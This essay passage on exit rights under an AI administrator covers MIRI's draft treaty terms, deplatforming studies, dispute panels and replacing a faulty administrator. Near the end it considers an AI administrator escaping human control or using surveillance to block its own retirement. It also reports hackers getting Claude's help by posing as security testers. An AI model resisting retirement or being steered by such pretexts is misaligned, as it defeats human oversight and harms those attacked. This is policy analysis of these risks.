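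Ukraine is negotiating over security guarantees again. In November 2026 an American envoy told reporters that any guarantee would go to Congress and should be unlikely ever to be used, but Kyiv had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria, 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*). Two days later, *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) reported that Washington would station no troops there.

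Other governments draw conclusions from cases like this one. Budjeryn asks what anyone could now promise North Korea to persuade it to disarm. Other groups will likewise watch what happens to the first group to leave an AI-administered order. If it disarms and the administrator then breaks its word, later groups will hide their weapons.

### MIRI's terms for leaving

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a state to disarm before it leaves. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where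 its owners could keep running existing AI models.

A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause. During those months it would have to help the coalition confirm that it could not build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand its large chip clusters and chip-making machines to custodians approved by the coalition's Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. The other members would also regard it as having given up any right to AI infrastructure.

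After a departing state's release, members could still take "protective actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These actions start with sanctions and can escalate to sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the disarmament duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. In a separate post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI justifies these duties by arguing that a state that left the coalition would be unusually dangerous, since the coalition would include the states with most of the world's AI hardware.

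The reasoning is sound, but the terms leave a former member worse off than a current one. A member with 10,000 chips can use them under supervision to diagnose diseases, while a state that has left cannot use them at all. This gives states a reason to stay, but it is harsh on a state that objects only to the inspections. An exit right could let such a state choose between keeping its chips under inspection and giving them up in return for being left alone. A state that gave up its chips could rent computing time in the coalition's monitored facilities. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the coalition would probably owe a harmless state something of this kind.

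Finke wanted a withdrawal clause mainly for members that see an outside state catching up in AI, but a member that left MIRI's agreement for this reason would have to give up the hardware it needed to compete. The clause is more useful to a state that thinks the inspectors are stealing its secrets, or that the largest members are running the agreement for their own benefit.

The terms would be much harder to apply to the two most important members, the United States and China, than to a member like Belgium. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, those two would at first, and perhaps permanently, make up the Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval, and the withdrawal article does not take away a Council member's vote when it gives notice. Either country could therefore refuse an inspection of its own sites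 during its last twelve months as a member. The other would have to rely on its spies and satellites and, if those found something, on its own power to act.

### Shut-off devices, licences and hardware abroad

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make withdrawal harder that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could each install devices in the other country's chip clusters that let them shut those clusters off permanently. Manufacturers could build new chips that work only while several states keep renewing a licence. Parties could also put important hardware in third countries, where the other parties could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

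Moscow's launch codes are the closest thing to a historical test of such locks. They left Ukraine with weapons it could not immediately use, and nobody fired one. Guest mentions recent research suggesting that Ukraine might have bypassed the codes, though many experts think this unlikely. It is safest to treat a lock as a delay that adds to the breakout time. A lock that takes 6 months to defeat would let 2 months' notice replace 8. This works only if nobody can start defeating the lock in secret, so inspectors would have to check it regularly.

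Devices that let each side shut off the other's chips act fastest, but they would make a crisis more dangerous. A state planning to leave would want to disable the other side's device first, and the other side would want to use it before it was disabled. A state whose hospitals and power grid ran on those chips could hardly refuse any demand from a government that could shut them off.

Expiring licences would be safer. If each lasted 30 days, a departing state could run its chips for at most 30 days after the others stopped renewing, and the others could resume renewing if they had made a mistake. Older chips, which lack the lock, would run without a licence until they wore out. A member might also withhold its approval over an unrelated dispute. Requiring approval from any three of five states would prevent this, but a departing state and two allies could then keep its chips running.

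Putting hardware in a third country makes confiscation easy but gives the host a lot of power, and the host may also decide to leave. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were in effect hosts of this kind in 1991.

### Force against those who have left

If other states may still bomb a country's data centres after it withdraws, the country can reasonably question how far withdrawal has released it from the rules.

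International law seems at first to support this complaint, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. MIRI's draft fits poorly with this rule, since it permits force against non-members for activities "in violation of" articles they have no duty to obey.

The convention allows some duties to outlast membership. A treaty can specify which obligations continue after withdrawal, and the departing state will have consented to those when it joined. Withdrawal also does not release a state from duties that international law imposes independently of the treaty. For example, a state that withdrew from the Genocide Convention would still be forbidden to commit genocide. These independent duties resemble a common core, but international law does not yet contain a general ban on building superintelligence.

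Scher and colleagues rely mainly on self-defence, which does not depend on any agreement with the target, so a state may also use it against a former partner. But Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers extend the right to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer extend it to a danger that is still developing.

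Nozick distinguishes arming from attacking. A superintelligence might do its damage without any further human decision, so training one is more like spinning the roulette wheel in his example than like acquiring a weapon. Whether force is justified to stop the training depends on how likely the damage is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If the chance is that high, a government's sincere belief that its own system will be safe should not protect the project from interference.

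Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a former member. The resolution imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test and ordered it to follow the obligations of the NPT's members, although it had already announced its withdrawal. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, North Korea was still a member of the UN, and many governments did not accept that it had left the NPT. The resolution is therefore not a clear example of a rule that binds a state after it has left.

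The precedent therefore shows that other states can hold a departing state to a rule through a broader organisation it still belongs to, but it gives little support to a coalition acting on its own. To get a similar resolution against a state building superintelligence, the United States and China would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Scher and colleagues also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

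A state that left MIRI's draft agreement would no longer have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, let foreign officials interview its researchers or report its medium-sized training runs. Members agree not to retaliate against a protective action that meets the draft's conditions, but a state that had left would be free to treat the same action as aggression.

A state that leaves would also lose the right to complain under the draft's dispute procedure that another state has misused protective actions, because only members may bring such complaints. It would still be exposed to force. Anyone who copies the draft should let former members bring complaints for as long as others may use force against them.

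One way to judge whether a departure is real is to ask whether the administrator would be entitled to use the same force against a group that had never lived under its rules as it uses against the departed group. It would be entitled to stop strangers from releasing a plague, so stopping a former member from doing so does not show that it still governs them. But it could not send troops to make strangers pay for its schools, so if it does this to a group that has supposedly left, the group is still under its rule.

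MIRI's ban on building superintelligence passes this test if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. The limit of 16 chips is harder to judge. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ operations. A single cluster of that size is not an emergency, and the limit mainly makes a forbidden run slow enough for somebody to notice. That could justify inspecting a somewhat larger cluster, but it would hardly justify bombing one.

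Scher and colleagues restrict the use of force in ways that an AI administrator could adopt. Protective actions should be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. States may not use them to annex territory or change a government. Whoever acts must publish, as soon as security permits, what they are targeting and what would make them stop. A departing region should insist on these limits in its exit agreement, because it will have less influence over the administrator after it leaves.

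### The order of the steps

When a departing party holds dangerous equipment, its exit needs an inventory, a transfer, verification, release and guarantees. Each side can detect a problem before the process ends.

| Step | What should happen | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The party lists its dangerous equipment, and inspectors make their own count | The counts differ and nobody can explain why |
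| Transfer or disabling | The party ships or destroys what is on the list, and the administrator pays for it | Either side adds conditions after the work has started |
| Verification | Inspectors from both sides follow the equipment to its destruction | Inspectors cannot enter a site, or fewer items arrive than left |
| Release | The administrator gives up its authority outside the common core on a fixed date | The administrator finds new reasons for delay after the checks are complete |
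| Guarantees | Guarantors protect the disarmed party | Guarantors put nothing in writing, miss a consultation or disown the promise when a government changes |

Inventories are often uncertain even when nobody is cheating. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that Ukraine had between 2,650 and 4,200 tactical weapons in 1991, while the Arms Control Association puts the number at 2,275. How easily inspectors can find AI chips depends largely on how their owners store them. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them in one building draw 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can often see the power lines and waste heat of a site that size. If the same chips were split into 625 groups of 16, each group would draw about 11 kilowatts, and inspectors would probably have to find them through sales records and informers.

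Both sides should take part in verification, as Ukraine did when its observers followed warheads into Russia. The administrator needs to know that the region has kept no weapons, and the region needs to know that the administrator has not added the surrendered weapons to its own stock, since they may one day be used against the region.

Release should be automatic once the checks are complete, unless inspectors can name a specific item that is missing. Otherwise the administrator could keep a harmless region waiting indefinitely by repeatedly asking for another search.

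Guarantees take full effect only after release, but the guarantors should sign them before the first shipment, while the departing party still has something to withhold. The Budapest Memorandum suggests that the text should cover any armed attack, whatever weapons the attacker uses, apply to whichever government the region has at the time, and state what the guarantors will do in response. At least one guarantor should be strong enough to act and have no ambition to take over the region. The region should keep weapons that can defend its border but cannot kill large numbers of outsiders.

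If the administrator is stronger than everybody else combined, no guarantor can restrain it. The human institutions that direct it could forbid it to enter the region and let the region's own inspectors check that it has moved its forces back. These measures would give the region some warning but would not protect it from an administrator that had escaped human control. A region that fears such an escape has a serious reason to refuse to disarm. That reason is weaker if the region's weapon is a plague, which would kill people who had no part in the dispute.

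Handing equipment over in stages can limit how much each side risks. Suppose a region has 100 warheads and gives up ten each time the guarantors put another tenth of their protection in place. If the guarantors stop after three rounds, the region still has 70, which is plenty to deter an attack. Staging does not work for pathogens, because a laboratory that keeps one vial out of a hundred can grow the rest again. The guarantors should have all their protection in place there before the region gives up anything.

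## What happens to people removed from online platforms

An administrator can watch a group more closely while it is under the administrator's rules than after it has left. An administrator that distrusts a group can keep it inside and observe it, or cut it off from everything the order provides. Online platforms face the same choice every day, and software makes many of their decisions. Removing a person or group from a platform is called deplatforming. The people removed did not ask to leave, but they end up outside the rules much as a departing party does, and researchers have followed what they do next.

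Removing someone from a platform can change how many people they reach, what they do elsewhere, and how hostile they and their followers become. It can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another.

### How many people they still reach

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter banned President Donald Trump. It also removed about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied these removals in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, they followed 599,686 American users who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle. Twitter removed 1,361 of these users, about one in 440, who had shared 24% of the group's misinformation.

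After Twitter banned accounts following the January 6th insurrection, users posted an average of 103 fewer tweets a day linking to misinformation. People who had followed the banned accounts but were not banned themselves also shared less of it. Many of those who had spread the QAnon conspiracy theory then chose to leave Twitter, according to UC Riverside (2024), where two of the researchers work. In the researchers' panel of users, the number sharing QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks. The researchers could not reliably say how much of the decline the bans caused, because the riot and the news coverage came at the same time (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*).

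A study of one platform cannot show whether the audience followed the banned accounts somewhere else. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) therefore measured Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They examined 165 removals of 101 influencers and compared each removed influencer with others whom platforms banned later. A year after a removal, searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and page views were 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention, so an operator that mainly wants to shrink someone's audience may not need a permanent ban.

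Removal seems to work less well against a large network than against a few prominent people. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from the years when Twitter was deleting false claims about vaccines and banning repeat offenders. The best-known American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets, but once the bans for repeat offenders began, their tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than earlier trends predicted, and other sceptical communities grew. Sceptics' share of the sample rose from roughly 25% to 60% by the end of 2022. The policy did not stop sceptics from gaining ground, though the worldwide vaccination campaign began in the same period and probably explains some of the increase. Broniatowski and colleagues think Twitter's open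 structure made it easy for nearby accounts to pick up what banned accounts had been spreading.

### Where they go

The most detailed study of a community's move to a new site is *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020). It covers two communities from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum that supported Trump, from posting. Both communities set up their own websites. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it, using more than 6 million posts by over 138,000 users.

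| Drop at the move, compared with the level the earlier trend predicted | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members per day | 36% | 96% |
| Posts per day | 54% | 55% |
| Active users per day | 63% | 81% |

The communities mostly lost casual members after the bans and kept the committed ones, so the people who moved posted more often than the average member had on Reddit. The researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites and matched 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. On Reddit, the matched members of r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts in the period, compared with 37 for all members, and those of r/Incels had averaged 320, compared with 20. After the move, they typically posted about 43% and 31% less, respectively. Some of that decline might have happened without any ban, since people in an unusually busy period tend to post less in the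 next one.

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used data from Americans who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing to compare 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, while the chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The researchers found no significant change across all fringe sites combined, although with so few Parler users they could have missed a modest one.

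These results are compatible. New people had kept coming across the two forums by accident on Reddit, and a standalone website could not replace that. Parler's users were already on a fringe site and had several close substitutes. How much a removal achieves therefore depends heavily on what else is available.

Even a coordinated effort may not close a community for good. In late 2022, several technology companies tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline. The forum had outages for some weeks, but the campaign lost momentum and users came back. Vu and Hutchings (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, found that the forum's activity and traffic settled at about half their earlier levels.

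Tracking people after they leave is difficult. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, studied Voat, a site that took in several banned Reddit communities. When Reddit banned a forum called FatPeopleHate, activity on its Voat counterpart rose from 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. But the share about moving from one site to the other fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Software that searched for such talk missed 87% of it, and four out of five of the posts it flagged were about something else. An administrator that tried to track a departed group by scanning its members' posts could easily make the same mistakes.

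Some people give up a fringe movement when its forum is banned. Reddit hosts r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave anti-feminist communities. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that the number of newcomers there rose by 174% after Reddit banned the incel forum r/Braincels and by 32% after it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who avoid women. The effect is encouraging but small, since only 46 and 21 of the additional newcomers, respectively, had come directly from the banned forums.

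### Whether they become more hostile

Members of r/The_Donald became more hostile after they moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Google's software to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, among posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as leftists. The toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. It also rose among the users they could match before and after the move, so the increase was not just due to more hostile members being the ones who moved. They found no significant change in the incel community.

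If toxicity rose by 42% across all posts on The_Donald's new site while the number of posts fell by 54%, the site had about a third fewer toxic posts than the old forum. That is an improvement if the harm depends on how many toxic posts people see, but much less reassuring if it depends on what the angriest members do.

The same split appears among people who stay on a platform after it bans their community. In June 2020 Reddit closed around 2,000 forums at once. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) compares about 17,000 regular members of the 15 most popular ones with a similar number of other users. Of the members, 15.6% stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with 1.8% of the other group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but 5% of them, about 700 people,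 became more than 70% more toxic. Some of these people would presumably have got worse anyway, and most did not post more than before or get more attention, so they did limited damage to Reddit.

Anger over removals from a platform often fades. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) estimated how extreme 762 survey respondents' politics were each day from the news links they shared. Respondents became more extreme immediately after the January 2021 bans, returned to their earlier level within a few weeks and then kept moving towards the centre. Similar Reddit users showed neither change. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the bans caused the changes, and conservatives were more likely to have stopped using Twitter by the end. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) found a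 comparable pattern after Facebook removed hate organisations. The organisations' closest followers reacted badly at first, but in the long run they too engaged less with hateful content.

When a platform removes a group, its followers may become calmer but stay loyal. Twitter removed the accounts of the Proud Boys, a violent far-right group, in August 2018. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang examined 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's supporters and found that the supporters stayed nearly as cohesive as before, although they may have begun to look for wider networks.

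Being able to reach opponents also seems to affect how toxic people are. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared people banned from Twitter with similar people who used both Twitter and Gettr, a right-wing alternative. People who used both were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with the other side. The banned users, who now depended entirely on fringe sites, differed mainly in how active they were on Gettr and how long they kept using it.

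### What a platform owes the people it removes

Platforms remove people quickly and often wrongly, so the procedure afterwards matters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends or closes an account must tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. It must do this by the time the suspension or closure takes effect, but it need not hold a hearing first. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone.

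If that fails, the user can go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which reviews suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other services, as well as complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

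The act also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal material. Platforms must warn the person first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. When deciding on a suspension, they must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of the person's posts, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent.

Users win a large share of their complaints. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The rate may be rising. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 17.7 million full or partial reversals out of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%, for the second half of 2025. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million complaints, so the total is a poor guide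 to what happens on a typical platform. These counts also include removed posts and hidden listings as well as closed accounts.

The 39% is the share of contested decisions that were reversed, not the error rate for all decisions. Platforms report billions of decisions every six months, and users contest perhaps one in a hundred, presumably the ones that seem most unfair. But many people who were wrongly removed never complain, so the number of mistakes could be well above the number of reversals.

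Few cases go further. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, and that its reviewers sided with users in over three-quarters of their rulings in the body's first months of work. But platforms often delayed or refused to engage with the body at all, according to Dawn. A party that an administrator has cut off would therefore need a reviewer whose decisions are binding on the administrator.

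People who report illegal content do worse than people who are removed. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested what happens when a platform refuses to act on such a report. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, reports HateAid's finding that 24% of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. The neighbours of a dangerous group are in a similar position, and an exit procedure should also let them object.

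### Bans by AI developers

AI developers remove people for what they ask a model to do, whether or not they publish anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbid using their models to build weapons or attack computer systems. They use software to look for violations, and they close the accounts involved.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by a Chinese state agency had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. They got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the affected organisations. It might never have found the other victims if it had closed the first account and looked no further, and the hackers could have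 kept using Claude against them if it had investigated without closing accounts.

A ban can also leave a dangerous person unobserved. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its software flagged conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not point to an imminent attack. The user opened a second account, and in February 2026 carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by requiring services that store users' content to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, though this still depends on somebody recognising the threat.

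Both companies let banned users appeal through an online form, but each company reviews its own decisions. This gives little protection to a virologist whose legitimate questions looked like an attempt to make a weapon. The EU's complaint rules fit the case poorly because they mainly cover services that spread users' content to the public, and most chatbot conversations are private. Developers also have a good reason not to explain a ban in full, because the explanation would help others avoid detection. An independent reviewer could avoid this problem by examining the evidence without publishing it.

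### When to watch and when to cut off

Most harm from speech depends on an audience, so a ban that halves the number of people who see a harassment campaign probably prevents a good part of the damage. But a catastrophe requires only enough people to carry it out. If five people can make a pathogen, shrinking a group from 10,000 members to 3,500 achieves very little unless the group loses some of those five or the equipment they need.

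Suppose some members of a group would attempt a catastrophe. If the administrator keeps the group under watch, it stops a share *w* of the attempts. If it cuts the group off, a share *k* of the attempts still goes ahead, and the administrator stops a share *u* of those from outside. Cutting the group off is safer only if

*k*(1 − *u*) < 1 − *w*.

If the administrator would stop 90% of attempts inside and 50% outside (invented figures), expulsion would reduce the number of successful attempts only if *k* were below 20%, meaning that expulsion itself prevented more than four in five attempts. The two Reddit communities lost between 63% and 81% of their active users, and casual members were the most likely to drop out. People committed enough to attempt a catastrophe would probably be among the last to give up.

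Removing people can work better than watching them when membership supplies the dangerous capability. If nine attempts in ten would fail without the administrator's AI models or laboratories, *k* is 10%, and cutting off access leaves half as many successful attempts as watching does. This is the best argument for account bans by AI developers. It weakens when people can download a capable model and run it on their own computers, where nobody sees what they ask.

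An administrator can also withdraw a dangerous tool without expelling anyone. Reddit does something similar when it quarantines a forum. Members can still post, but the forum disappears from search results and visitors see a warning before entering. Earlier research that Ahmed reviews found that quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but hardly changed how existing members behaved. An administrator could similarly close a dangerous group's laboratory and limit its recruitment while leaving its members' homes, incomes and ordinary contacts alone. The members would remain visible and have less reason to hide.

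An administrator could probably see less after an expulsion than the studies of platforms suggest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites, partly because private channels would have been much harder to study. A group planning a catastrophe would move to private channels instead.

They also suggest that platforms should ban a community while it is still small, because it will grow more slowly afterwards. An administrator could apply the same reasoning to a group that has just begun to attract followers, but it would have less evidence that the group was dangerous, and a mistake would harm the members far more. Someone banned from Reddit can join another site the same afternoon, but a worldwide administrator may be a person's only source of medicine or electricity. The administrator should therefore have to prove its case to an independent body before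 it expels anyone, and until then should do no more than lock the laboratory.

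## Judging disputed departures and replacing the administrator

When an order covers everyone, it is hard to find an independent body to judge whether a departure is too dangerous. The administrator, a human court, a mixed panel or the members who stay behind could each decide, but each has a motive to refuse.

### Who decides

The administrator knows the most about a departing party because it has watched them for years. But it loses authority whenever someone leaves, and its own behavior may be the reason they are leaving. Accurate decisions would not fully resolve this conflict of interest. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that automation that weakens reason-giving, documentation and appeal undermines a state's right to govern through law. The administrator should present the case against a departure and leave the decision to someone else.

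Members who stay would suffer if a departure led to a catastrophe, which gives them some claim to decide whether to allow it, but they would also lose the leavers' land and taxes. On 2 December 2026, Papua New Guinea's parliament voted 81 to 25 against independence for Bougainville, an island region where 97.7% of voters had supported it in a 2019 referendum. The referendum result needed 75% support in parliament, according to Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *Bougainville independence* reports that some members opposed independence outright and others doubted that the region was ready to govern itself, while the prime minister, James Marape, cited a duty to keep the nation united. All these objections would apply equally to a region that threatened nobody.

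Judges have less to lose from a departure, but the public would blame them for releasing a group that later caused a plague and would hardly notice a harmless group they kept in. Courts are good at protecting people whom both sides have overlooked. In May 2026 a court in Alberta set aside the approval of a petition for a referendum on leaving Canada. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), the court found that the First Nations with treaties in the province had a right to be heard first. Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026) explains that after another judicial decision on 29 June, officials checked the signatures and declared the petition successful. About 75% of voters chose to remain in Canada that October, according to the preliminary count in BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation.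 Live updates* (2026).

An article in Policy Options (2026) cites the stricter view that Alberta may not secede with its present borders unless its Indigenous peoples consent. Under an AI administrator, a court could respect such a minority's wishes by letting its land stay in the order while everyone else remains free to leave. A court also needs clear rules, and Mason and Koch (2026) complain in *A Mess and Minefield* that Canada's law on secession still lacks them.

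A mixed panel could include people chosen by the departing party, people chosen by those who stay, and technical experts. Its voting rule strongly affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each of five members has a 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, independently of the others. If three votes are needed to refuse a departure, the panel wrongly refuses about 0.9% of harmless groups and releases about 0.9% of dangerous ones. If one vote is enough, it releases almost no dangerous groups but refuses 41% of harmless ones.

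Real panels would do worse than this because members who all read the same misleading file from the administrator will make the same mistake, so a panel needs its own inspectors. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that a group of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans could settle what the night watchman's rules mean, or that the night watchman could simulate a panel and do what the panel would agree on. A simulated panel would be a poor substitute for a real one in a dispute about exit, since the departing party would have to trust the administrator to run the simulation honestly. A mixed panel with a right of appeal to a court is probably the best arrangement.

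### What a 99% accurate test does

Any judge will need a way to tell dangerous applicants from harmless ones. Suppose a million groups apply to leave, 100 of them are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 99% of the dangerous groups and 99% of the harmless ones.

| | Refused | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

About 1% of the groups that fail the test are dangerous. A court that asked whether a group was more likely than not to be dangerous would have to release all 10,098, including the 99 dangerous ones. But a 1% chance that a group will cause a catastrophe is far too high to ignore.

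Retesting the groups that failed would help the harmless ones. If the second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 98 dangerous groups and 100 harmless ones would fail both. Refusing those 198 would be much easier to defend, but two dangerous groups would leave instead of one. A second test that used the same records would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Refusing full exit to every group that fails the test is a bad policy even if the judge is willing to wrong 9,999 harmless groups. The one dangerous group that passed still leaves, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. The 99 dangerous groups that failed stay inside, still dangerous and with a new grievance, and the administrator has to keep watching them.

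A better use of the test would be to decide how closely to inspect a group after it leaves. Every group that left would remain bound by the common core, and those that failed the test would also hand over dangerous equipment and accept frequent inspections. If the extra inspections cost $100,000 a year for each group, the total would be about $1 billion, or 13 cents for each of the eight billion people who, on Nozick's principle, should pay for them. A judge should refuse exit only if no conditions would work, for example when a group is leaving for another star and will not take an enforcer.

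### Rules for the hearing

Human rights law already limits when a state may stop someone from leaving. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) allows restrictions only if a law provides for them with precise criteria and they are necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. A restriction must also be the least intrusive one that would work, and restrictions must remain exceptions to the right to leave.

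Under these principles, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict the departure, and stricter restrictions should require more proof. A failed test, together with evidence that the departing group has dangerous equipment or could soon get it, should be enough to justify inspections. To refuse exit, the administrator should have to identify a specific danger and show that inspections and a handover would not contain it. The departing group should have to disclose its equipment, because it knows best what it has.

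Losing taxpayers should not count as a danger. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law, economic reasons can never justify restricting the right to leave one's country. The European rules protect only individuals, so a seceding region could not rely on them, but the same reasoning applies to groups. The guide also notes that the right to leave does not include a right to take one's property without restriction, so a departing group could still be barred from taking a stock of pathogens.

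A restriction also has to prevent the harm that supposedly justifies it. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia*, Russia had barred the applicants from travelling abroad for years because they had once had access to state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, since the applicants could have passed on the secrets without travelling. Similarly, keeping a virologist from emigrating does little to contain a recipe she could send in a message.

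Evidence that describes how to make a weapon is difficult to share. The panel, any appeal court, and a security-cleared advocate for the departing party should see all of it. The party should see everything except the dangerous details. The panel's inspectors should take their own samples, because the administrator could have chosen or altered the evidence it submits.

The Bougainville dispute shows why a hearing needs a deadline. The two governments consulted for seven years after the referendum, often about parliament's role in approving the result, and agreed on the process only in June 2025, with an independent moderator's help. An exit right could give the panel six months and an appeal court three more. If either missed its deadline, the party would leave under the standard conditions unless inspectors named a specific unresolved danger. Dangerous equipment would stay locked up in the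 meantime.

A refusal should also expire. The European Court of Human Rights requires authorities to reassess long restrictions on movement periodically. After the Bougainville vote, Marape proposed 15 years of greater self-government, after which parliament could consider independence again. That is much too long to wait if the only obstacle is a pathogen that may have a vaccine next year. A refusal could lapse after twelve months unless the administrator proved its case again, and the panel could review inspection conditions every two or three years.

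### When the administrator has gone wrong

None of this works if the administrator falsifies the evidence or ignores the ruling. People then need to be able to leave together or replace the administrator. Fehlinger raised the question of leaving together in 2001, when discussing the Sysop.

*A night-watchman ASI* proposes letting a consensus of the world's major powers change the night watchman's duties or retire it. The rule would not name the United States and China, since they may not matter in a hundred years. A footnote compares naming them to keeping an old treaty that gave great power to the Vatican.

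Requiring consensus stops one country from turning the night watchman into its own weapon, but it also lets one country keep a faulty one in place. If five powers each had an 80% chance of recognising a fault, and judged independently, all five would agree only about a third of the time. A power that benefited from the fault would also have a reason to withhold its agreement. If a simple majority were enough, three powers could retire the night watchman in order to invade the other two. A reasonable compromise is to let a minority pause the night watchman's self-improvement and any expansion of its duties, but to require a large majority, though not unanimity, to retire it.

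The most serious objection is that the arrangement could become a permanent tyranny. One commenter calls a global monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and regards that as an existential risk in itself. To keep its position, the night watchman would have to monitor people closely enough to prevent attempts to overthrow it. Human tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused orders or a foreign power intervened. An AI that controlled all the world's weapons would not age or need soldiers, and there would be no foreign power to intervene.

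Under the proposal, the night watchman has a limited role and is only a transition. It would let countries form a world government, provided nobody coerced them. These limits are reassuring if the night watchman keeps to them. But surveillance that could catch a violent plot could also catch people organising a lawful campaign to retire it, so a faulty night watchman could suppress the campaign before any vote. The commenter would prefer more freedom and faster progress on defensive technology, which would avoid the tyranny but leave people exposed to any weapon that defences could not stop.

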